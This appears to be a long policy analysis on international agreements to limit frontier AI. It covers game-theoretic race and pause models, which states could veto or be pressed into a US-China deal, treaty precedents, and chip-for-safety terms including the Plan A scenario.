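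Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would solve this problem, because it leaves the rewards for deploying first unchanged. Tan recommends sharing the value of safe AGI instead. In the example, the second state would have to receive about 48% of that value before the suicide region disappeared. If the loss from a catastrophe were 400, the required share would be almost 49%. In Tan's model, then, a worse potential catastrophe calls for slightly larger concessions. The model also implies that a limited AI disaster would not stop a race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

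A disaster might even speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose Arden thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and Brel's has a 50% chance. Arden then expects that deploying first would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 20 if the harm from a catastrophe is 200 and 40 if it is 400. The worse Arden thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to deploy before Brel.

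Some rivals may care so much about relative power that they give little weight to the dangers of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by ψ, the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone always becomes less secure by this measure, so both race. But if ψ is 1.5 and both states give up 10 units of capability, each loses 10 units of security from its own cut and gains 15 from its rival's, so both end up more secure. Equal cuts can therefore benefit fierce rivals even if they have no fear of losing control of AI, provided each can verify the other's cut.

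### Which state would need compensation

If the two sides start from different positions, danger may persuade only one of them to pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is harder to persuade. A leader with a 90% chance of winning keeps that chance if both states pause, so it accepts a mutual pause at any level of danger. The laggard keeps only its 10% chance, so it prefers racing unless C is above 3.66.

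In another model, the leader is the one that may need an inducement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report series on hardware-enabled guarantees, consider agreements that rely on a secure processor built into each AI chip. The processor could prove to other states how the owner was using the chip, or block uses the agreement prohibits.

Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. They suggest that an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. At 10%, the expected value of breaking the agreement is 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times the state's chance of winning the race that follows, so the state will comply if that chance is below 74%. If the other state can detect violations quickly, the chance of winning should stay close to 50%, which makes cheating worth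 about 0.68, compared with 1 for complying.

A leading state is less certain to join in the first place. Aarne and Petrie argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values. At their own example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. It would join without any inducement if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. The table shows how much more the agreement would have to offer this state at different estimates of that chance.

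| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Value of racing to the leader | Extra value the leader needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 15% | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.96 | None |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could supply the extra value through concessions. With a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard, so even after giving up 0.08 it would be much better off than if it raced. But it is hard to find something that the leader wants and the laggard can credibly deliver.

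The two models differ on who needs compensation because they assume different agreements. The pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues preserves the leader's advantage, while the agreement in the model by Aarne and Petrie treats both states equally, so the leader gives up its advantage. By the same reasoning, a freeze that preserved the American lead might have to include compensation for China, while an agreement that allowed China to catch up might have to include compensation for the United States. Fear of catastrophe reduces the compensation needed in both cases.

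Aarne and Petrie probably make agreement look easier than it is, as they acknowledge, because they treat defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would prefer defeat, which makes racing more attractive than they assume. Their formula also implies that even a state that was sure to win would keep the agreement if the chance of catastrophe exceeded a third. (The paper gives a threshold of two-thirds, which doesn't follow from the formula.) They accept that the implication is unrealistic, because a state with a large enough lead could use some of it to develop AI more carefully.

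Chips that block prohibited uses make enforcement stronger, but they also give a bigger head start to a state that finds a way around the block, because its rival's chips remain restricted. Agreements that only verify what states do avoid this problem, but they leave both sides with plenty of unrestricted chips to use if the agreement collapses.

### Why a pause becomes harder to sustain

Two states that both prefer a pause may still lose the ability to enforce it. In Gan's model, the leader is six months ahead, but the follower would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped, because the follower learns partly from the leader's work and has less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader therefore has twelve months to discover a breakout and restart its own programme.

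The follower needs less time to catch up as compute grows during the pause. After one year of full compliance it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual compliance, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from an open race. A detection risk of at least 32% deters cheating, because at 32% the expected payoff from cheating is about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as from compliance. To keep the risk this high as the response time shrinks, the countries must spend more and more on monitoring. The cost reaches the 1.5 that each country gains from a pause over a race when the response time falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

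| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

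Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan assumes that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe during a pause from 10% to 6.8%. When monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't fail at month 31.8, because a breakout that late would not succeed before the 36-month pause in the example ends. A five-year pause, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes in its Plan A, would need much better monitoring or other terms to last.

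Gan's illustrative inputs include the chance of catastrophe (10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do), the cost of monitoring, and the value each country places on survival and on strategic control of AI. Gan notes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of these last two values. The follower's six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the growth rate of compute is also an assumption. The finding that response times shrink as compute grows is more reliable than any particular month, because it holds for any positive growth rate so long as the countries keep adding compute while freezing their capabilities.

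The last row of the table supports the earlier warning about granting a follower's demand for chips. A follower with the leader's compute could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for the leader to respond. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between countries this closely matched could at least begin.

Other concessions could make the pause last longer. In Gan's example, the countries expect equal shares of strategic control whether they race or cooperate. If the leader would get 60% in both cases, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month the pause can be sustained falls from 18.9 to 2.9. If the leader instead promised the follower an equal share under the agreement while still expecting 60% from a race, the last month would be about 17 by Gan's formulas. The leader would still be better off than in a race, so this concession would serve its own interest.

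In this model, greater danger doesn't always make a pause easier to sustain. Gan also tried the model with estimates from the simulations behind the example, which give a race an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let the follower break out than restart the race, so it can't deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the threat to restart it is credible, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. When Gan instead lowered the risk from a race to 28%, the pause was worth so little that the countries could sustain it for only 0.1 months. This kind of deterrence works only if governments fear a race enough to pay for a pause, but not so much that they would be afraid to respond to cheating.

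Secrecy can also leave a rival less time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to companies that develop systems internally before releasing them. The longer this delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies can hold development to the pace of safety research only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is high, they can do so whatever the delay. But mutual racing is also stable in this version of the model at any level of danger, so the companies might still fail to coordinate on the better outcome.

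### Who has to believe in the danger

These models depend on what governments believe about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments share one assessment of it, but their formulas also work when the assessments differ. With the same numbers as before, each state expects 60 if both take care, and 60 minus the shared cost if both hurry. Suppose Brel thinks this cost is 30 and Arden thinks it is 0. Arden then expects 60 either way, so it gains nothing from a slowdown and will refuse one that costs it anything to verify. Brel expects only 30 from a race, so it would give Arden something worth up to 30 in return for an agreement that Arden would keep.

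If both governments fear AI, that fear can therefore replace concessions. If only one does, it may have to offer concessions to the other. It also has a reason to hide its fear, since a rival that knew about it could ask for more. If Xi fears AI more than Trump does, as their public statements suggest, Beijing might have to offer more for a mutual limit than Washington would. But Xi's statements may be diplomatic, and China has shown no sign of wanting to make concessions for a slowdown.

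Roussel and colleagues think that governments' fear of AI is growing. They cite open letters from AI researchers, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that the subject has become respectable, but much weaker evidence that any leader now thinks losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good, because declarations and institutes don't require governments to give up capability. Both governments refused to slow down in September 2026, which suggests that they are still not afraid enough for a pause to be in their interest, or that neither trusts the other to keep to one.

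A leader who believes AI is dangerous may still accept the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In most of these models, this would be rational provided they saw defeat as nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Reassuring them about what happens to the loser might then do more to stop them than further evidence that AI is dangerous.

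Estimates of the danger could also change as a race goes on. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race in which risks accumulate over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. But if a government waits for proof of danger, compute may have grown enough by then to make a pause harder to enforce.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. But Roussel and colleagues point out that the American election cycle can lead a government to put short-term results ahead of the country's long-term interest.

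Almost all of these models have only two players. Tan expects the suicide region to persist with more players, because every state would still bear the cost of a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be rational in fewer circumstances as players are added. If a third state could build superintelligence, the first two would gain less safety by pausing, and the third might not share their fear of superintelligence.

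## Which states must be satisfied, and which can be left out or pressed to join?

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, a third country could still make the limit fail. Waiting until every government liked the terms would be impractical, so the two countries would need to know which governments could ruin the agreement.

### A test for veto players

A state is a veto player in an AI agreement if it could defeat the agreement's purpose on its own before the agreement expires. The number of veto players depends on the agreement's length, because most countries would need time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably reach their level in a couple of years. A one-year pause would therefore have two veto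 players, while a ten-year pause might have several more.

The purpose matters because a state can break a rule without doing much harm. Suppose a country outside the agreement has 10,000 advanced chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about three days, but the resulting model would be weaker than many that companies already sell. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the line above which California law treats a model as frontier.

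A state can also pass the test without training anything itself, if it supplies chips or data centres to someone who does.

### Frontier developers and chip suppliers

Any agreement that lasts more than a few months must satisfy the United States and China. Developers in these two countries build the majority of the most capable models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models, but in July 2026 their estimated compute was below California's frontier threshold.

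Even fewer companies control the supply of chips. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, Scher and colleagues' group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' smallest features. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the chips' memory, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in manufacturing.

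The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could each undermine a limit on AI by supplying a state outside the agreement. Each could also hold up chip production, but the resulting shortage would help to enforce the limit. Taiwan matters most because selling finished chips is the quickest way to supply an outsider. If the Netherlands sold chip-making machines, they would take years to have an effect, because the buyer would still have to build a factory and learn to run it. Even Taiwan couldn't keep selling for long against the others' wishes, because TSMC needs Dutch machines, Korean memory and American designs.

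The Dutch government wants to protect its chip industry. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, citing economic security, jobs and keeping its "leading role in the global chip sector" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026). But it was still arguing with Washington over whether ASML could sell and service less advanced machines in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win*. It would probably judge an AI agreement largely by its effect on those sales.

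Taiwan had been invited to join Pax Silica at that time but had not signed. An agreement that included China would be more awkward for Taiwan, because Beijing claims the island and would not accept it as a fellow signatory. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's dependence on their chips helps deter a Chinese attack, so they would have good reason to resist a plan that moved chip production elsewhere or put Chinese inspectors in TSMC's factories.

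### States with large data centres, and Russia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are buying computing power on a scale that few countries can match. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to one company in each country. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 35,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days. Few people in either country have built a frontier model, but both countries could try to recruit people who have.

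Both need American permission to get more chips. The United States relaxed its chip curbs on the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), so the Emirates seem to have bargained well. If American suppliers stopped selling, the Emirates could still use the chips they had, but these would wear out and fall behind newer ones.

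India, which has far more engineers and less compute, joined Pax Silica in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers see the coalition as a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. A government that expects such a club to form has a reason to join, whatever it thinks of the club's other aims.

France has a well-known developer in Mistral and wants more control over its own technology. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, including Emirati money for a very large data-centre campus. France and the Emirates might each be unable to defeat a limit alone but able to do it together, with French researchers and Emirati capital, so negotiators would have to apply the test to likely partnerships as well as to single states.

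Russia fails the test on present capability because it has no frontier AI developer and its access to chips is poor. Klerk.ru reported in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* that the Russian government accepted the founding agreement of China's AI organisation by a decree that took effect on 26 November 2026. Russia also promotes its own approach to AI governance at the United Nations and the BRICS group of emerging economies. It could matter more as the host of a secret AI project, because its nuclear weapons would protect the project from attack, whoever had supplied the chips.

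The table applies the test to a limit on frontier training that both the United States and China have joined. The answers are judgements and would change if training needed far fewer chips.

| State | Source of leverage | Could it defeat a two-year limit? | Could it defeat a ten-year limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China | Frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Finished chips | Possibly | Possibly |
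| Netherlands | Chip-making machines | No | Possibly, by equipping an outsider |
| Japan, South Korea | Chemicals and memory | No | Unlikely alone |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Data centres and money | Unlikely | Possibly, if they can replace their chips |
| India, France | Engineers and growing compute | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Russia | Safety from attack | No | Unlikely without a supplier |

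### Two coalitions competing for the same states

The United States and China have both begun to organise these countries into coalitions, but neither coalition limits AI development. Seven states signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

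On 15 November ten of the participants, including India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further declaration that economic security is fundamental to national security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the official statement, shows that they agreed to protect sensitive technologies together and to set up working groups. They accepted no cap on training or chips.

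China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Iran, Vietnam and others signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members and said China was the first to formally approve the agreement (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

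WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Each member has one vote, and members decide by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus, Sytnik explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. No G7 or EU country was a founder. At the first summit, Iran asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models and criticised technological restrictions, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Many other governments want something similar. Schwab and colleagues observe that many states outside the frontier are more concerned about getting a fair share of AI's benefits than about its risks.

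Kazakhstan joined both coalitions. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on a draft American letter warning countries that they could not belong to both. The letter had not been sent when The Next Web published *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer doubted the strategy because many governments already worry about depending on the United States and do not know whether Trump's policies will last.

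The rivalry between the United States and China gives smaller states some bargaining power, since a country that one side treats badly can turn to the other. Smaller states would lose most of that power if the two jointly led an effort to limit AI, so a US-China agreement could make it easier to bring in everyone else.

### When the others can go ahead without a state

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in the Partial Test Ban Treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to join because they still needed such tests to develop their own weapons. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

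The treaty still achieved one of its main aims, reducing radioactive fallout. The United Nations estimates that atmospheric tests had a combined force of roughly 410 megatons before the treaty and about 30 after it, all from French or Chinese tests. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. It allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

France and China could not defeat the treaty's purpose because the harm from fallout adds up with each test. If outsiders cause 7% of the harm, the members still prevent most of it by stopping their own tests. Some dangers from AI may work the same way. For example, criminals might do less damage if fewer companies released models that were good at hacking.

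Leaving states out could be riskier when the danger is loss of control. The MIRI team argues that a single careless project outside the agreement could cancel out every member's restraint. On that view, any state able to build a dangerous system within the agreement's term effectively has a veto, however small its share of the world's AI. The Partial Test Ban is a good precedent only for leaving out states that can't reach the dangerous level in time.

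### Benefits, protection and threats

Pressure works by making it worse for a state to stay outside an agreement. A state that joins under threat still prefers joining to staying out, so the participation claim holds even if the state ends up worse off than it was before anyone proposed the agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 combined pressure with benefits. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Several of the non-nuclear states also relied on American military protection, which the treaty did not mention.

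West Germany faced the Soviet army, and many of its politicians thought the NPT would make their country permanently inferior. The United States kept troops there and gave it a voice in NATO's nuclear planning. Negotiators also let Euratom, the European nuclear agency, carry out much of the inspection work, which eased German fears about industrial spying. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that American threats to withdraw protection also mattered. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969, after a change of government, and ratified it in 1975.

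The Soviet Union wanted the NPT largely because it would bind West Germany. A state that could not defeat an agreement alone can therefore still be necessary if another necessary state insists that it join. The same could happen with AI if China refused to accept limits unless Japan did, or if the United States refused unless Russia did.

South Korea signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1975. After the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in the early 1970s, President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. American officials threatened to block financing for a nuclear power station and to reconsider the alliance. South Korea then ratified the treaty and cancelled the French plant the following year, and the remaining American troops stayed.

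Taiwan began its own nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and continued it after ratifying the NPT in 1970. The United States forced it to stop extracting plutonium in the 1970s. Taiwan then lost its American defence treaty and resumed secret work in the 1980s. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Inspections had continued after Taiwan lost its United Nations seat in 1971, under an arrangement that included the United States. A similar arrangement might let inspectors into TSMC's factories without requiring Beijing to recognise Taiwan as a state.

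In all three cases the United States had unusual leverage because it protected the country it was pressing. South Korea and Taiwan also show that a state's signature doesn't always mean its security interests are satisfied. Both pursued nuclear weapons when they felt less protected, and Taiwan did so while it was a member of the treaty.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India called the treaty discriminatory, but it also feared China and had failed to get security guarantees it trusted from the nuclear powers. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998. Pakistan, which refused to sign unless India did, tested its own weapons within weeks of India's 1998 tests. Israel had secretly built weapons by the late 1960s, and after 1969 the United States stopped pressing it to sign.

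The treaty survived these refusals. It now has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The hold-outs' weapons threatened their neighbours far more than they threatened most members, so Mexico or Sweden could stay in the treaty without much risk. India even gained from holding out. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted it from their ban on trade with countries that had not accepted full inspections. If an AI coalition made a similar exception for a late joiner, other states would have a reason to hold out.

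### Payments and trade restrictions

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required members to stop trading these chemicals with non-members and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply.

China and India objected to the Montreal Protocol, arguing that rich countries had damaged the ozone layer and should pay for replacements for the chemicals responsible. In 1990 the members set up a three-year fund of $160 million and agreed to add $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009.

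Trade restrictions on countries outside an agreement to limit AI become stronger as more countries join. Suppose joining would cost a small country 10 a year, and a complete ban on trade in AI chips and services would cost it 20. If the members control half of that trade, staying out also costs the country 10, so it has no reason to prefer either choice. If the members also offer it computing power worth 4 a year, it will join once they control more than 30% of the trade. The order in which countries join therefore matters. If only one of the United States and China had joined, a small country could buy from the other, but once both had joined it would have almost nobody left to buy from.

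Ozone was an easier problem in one respect, because companies soon found affordable substitutes for the chemicals and countries gave up little by joining the treaty. A government that wants frontier AI for military reasons may see no substitute for it.

### Proposals for AI

The MIRI team's plan begins with the United States and China. Other countries would get access to the members' monitored computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help. The founders would pay most of the early cost of monitoring outsiders, which small countries could not afford.

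Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chip-making machines, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members could not fund, teach or host forbidden research anywhere. Inside the coalition, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project by cyberattack, and finally seize or disable the hardware. The model treaty on the book's website allows military action as a last resort against both members and non-members, including countries that have withdrawn.

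The two versions of the plan differ on who would govern. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft proposes a council of 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which could order an inspection by simple majority. The United States and China could be outvoted on inspecting their own data centres, so they would probably prefer the smaller council. But Russia and France would have less reason to join a body that gave them no say.

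The Secure Chips Agreement that Haydn Belfield proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies mainly on restricting chip imports. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work better than controls on nuclear technology because AI chips have fewer suppliers. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

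Most countries are far from qualifying for such a certificate. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found only 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The agreement would put strong pressure on importers such as India and the United Arab Emirates to pass these laws. It would put less pressure on China, which is building its own chip industry, and almost none on the United States.

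*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking data centres. Each state would hold back as long as it believed that a race would end in sabotage, and none would have to grant a rival's demands. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence and calls it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

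### Whether pressure would backfire

Countries that lose access to foreign chips have a stronger reason to make their own, as China is doing. A country that Washington shuts out can also still run capable AI by using models that others have already trained. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, are free to download and passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web.

The MIRI team replies that the chip supply chain is too complex for almost anyone to copy. Despite its size, China is making slow progress in its attempt to reproduce every step. If China were inside the coalition, the countries left outside would have much smaller industries and no large supplier. This is a good defense of an agreement that the United States and China lead together, but not of an American coalition that tries to restrain China by denying it chips.

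Denying chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 five years from now. Outsiders with little compute would probably improve their algorithms more slowly, and the MIRI team expects this much progress to take them many years. The members would still have to use that time to bring in the remaining countries.

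Threats of force can escalate. Suppose a coalition thinks a foreign project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do the coalition 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm from ignoring it is 100. A strike would certainly stop the project but do the coalition 20 units of harm. The strike is worth it against a state that can't retaliate. If the state has nuclear weapons and a nuclear war would also do 1,000 units of harm, the strike is worth it only if the chance that it starts such a war is below 8%. The threat is therefore least believable against the United States, China and Russia. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test but decided against it.

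A state might also misread what is happening in a rival's data centre, and so attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states agree in advance on which projects would provoke a response, start with the mildest measures, and build data centres far from cities. These steps would reduce the danger, but rivals would have to negotiate some of them, and each would want terms that suited its own programme.

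The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can deal with a state that seeks a forbidden technology. Neither example is very encouraging, since North Korea kept its weapons despite severe sanctions and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the air strikes. Other countries could likewise lose track of an AI model after attacking a data centre if the developers had already copied the model elsewhere.

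## What terms could meet states' compute and security demands?

Threats are least believable against the United States and China, so a limit on frontier AI would need terms that both governments prefer to no deal. China has complained about American chip controls for years, so access to compute is the obvious thing to offer it. But most proposed agreements would limit compute, and if negotiators met China's demand in full, there might be little left for an agreement to limit.

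### Trading chips for safety

The two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, ran into this problem. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. That demand has persisted. A columnist for Townhall (2026) met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories, who all made the same complaints, beginning with export controls and remote access to compute. The columnist, who supports Trump's policy, took the complaints as proof that it was working.

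In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would loosen its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Imported chips could greatly increase China's computing power. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If a B300 has the computing power of two and a half H200s, the one million H200s that the American sales rule could allow would equal 400,000 B300s, or two and a half times Huawei's highest estimated output.

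The United States would give up part of its lead by supplying China with chips in exchange for safety rules. Anthropic calls export controls very successful and thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation, though it competes with those laboratories. Singer wants Washington to reject any such deal. One good reason to do so is that China could drop a safety rule in a day, whereas the United States could not take back chips it had delivered. The chips would also make a breakout faster and so harder to deter, as in the hypothetical example of Arden and Brel.

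The United States has traded chip access with China before, but China made no commitment on AI in return. Fortune (2025) quoted a semiconductor researcher who linked licences for Nvidia's H20 chip to that summer's trade truce with Beijing. The US government then also required a 15% share of the revenue. Chip access therefore seems more negotiable than Greer's remark about "crown jewels" suggests.

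Rewarding one country for joining can also encourage others to refuse. If China received chips for signing, India and the United Arab Emirates would have a reason to hold out for chips too. Members could reduce this incentive by publishing a rule that gave every country compute according to, say, its population, so that no country would get more by waiting. The Montreal Protocol's members did not strictly follow such a rule, since they promised extra money if China and India joined.

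### Compute with conditions

A supplier can keep some control over chips by attaching conditions to their use. The closest existing examples are the American chip partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as possible prototypes that build transparency and security requirements into the data centres. The Gulf states get compute they could not make themselves, and the United States gets some say over who uses it. China would probably value such an offer less, because accepting it would mean depending on a rival that could cut off the supply.

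Another option is to let a country use advanced models without letting it train them. This would meet an economic interest in better medicine or cheaper software, and the other side would give up only computing time. But it would do little for Brel's military, which would be very unlikely to plan its missile defences on Arden's servers. It could also help a country develop advanced models of its own, because with enough access it can train them on the answers it gets.

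A supplier can also deliver benefits in stages. Suppose Arden promises Brel benefits worth 12, and Brel could gain 5 by breaking out. If Arden delivers everything at once, Brel has no further benefits to lose. If Arden delivers 1 a month, Brel complies for seven months, after which the remaining 5 is no more than it could gain by breaking out. If the benefits are chips, which accumulate, and each monthly delivery raises the value of a breakout by 0.5, breaking out becomes the better option after the fifth month. Benefits that don't help a breakout, such as lower tariffs, would deter one for longer, and benefits with no final instalment would work better still. The recipient also risks late delivery, as North Korea found when its promised reactors fell far behind schedule.

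If an agreement compensates states through trade for accepting limits on AI, a tariff dispute could end those limits. The trade truce between the United States and China is only temporary.

Sharing the economic gains from AI might satisfy small countries, but would be much harder between great powers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two economies started equal, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. To restore equality, the United States would have to give China about 45% of its output. A government worried about relative power would probably rather limit the difference in growth than rely on a transfer of that size.

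### Equal ceilings and fixed shares

An agreement could set the same ceiling for every country or give each a fixed share. An equal ceiling on model capability would still preserve some of the American lead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. If the United States and China both had to stop at the same level of capability, China could catch up in quality, but the United States could still run five times as many copies of its best model.

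A fixed ratio of total compute would also settle the number of AI copies each state could run. A 5 to 1 ratio in its favor would suit the United States and lock China into its present position. A government may still accept a smaller share if it gains security in another way, as Japan did in the Washington Naval Treaty. China might accept less compute in return for assurances about its nuclear forces, although no one is known to have proposed this.

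Compute is harder to divide by ratio than battleships were. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so a ratio based on the number of chips would favour the United States. Negotiators would need a common unit of computing power and would have to revise it as chip designs changed. Better algorithms could also upset the balance even if no state added chips.

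### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for combining such terms is Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The group forecasts AI development, but it offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips by telling manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. Each government continues to regulate its own companies. From the early 2030s they gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause with AI at roughly the level of the best human experts and use it to work on safety.

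| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up from about 2030 | Its lead in algorithms, because companies must publish their research | The secrecy of its research and data centres |
| Receives from about 2030 | Assurance that China is not racing in secret | An enforced tie in a race it was losing |
| Early 2030s | Same rising ceiling | Same rising ceiling |
| Share of world compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% |
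| Share of a reserve of stored chips | 80% | 8% |

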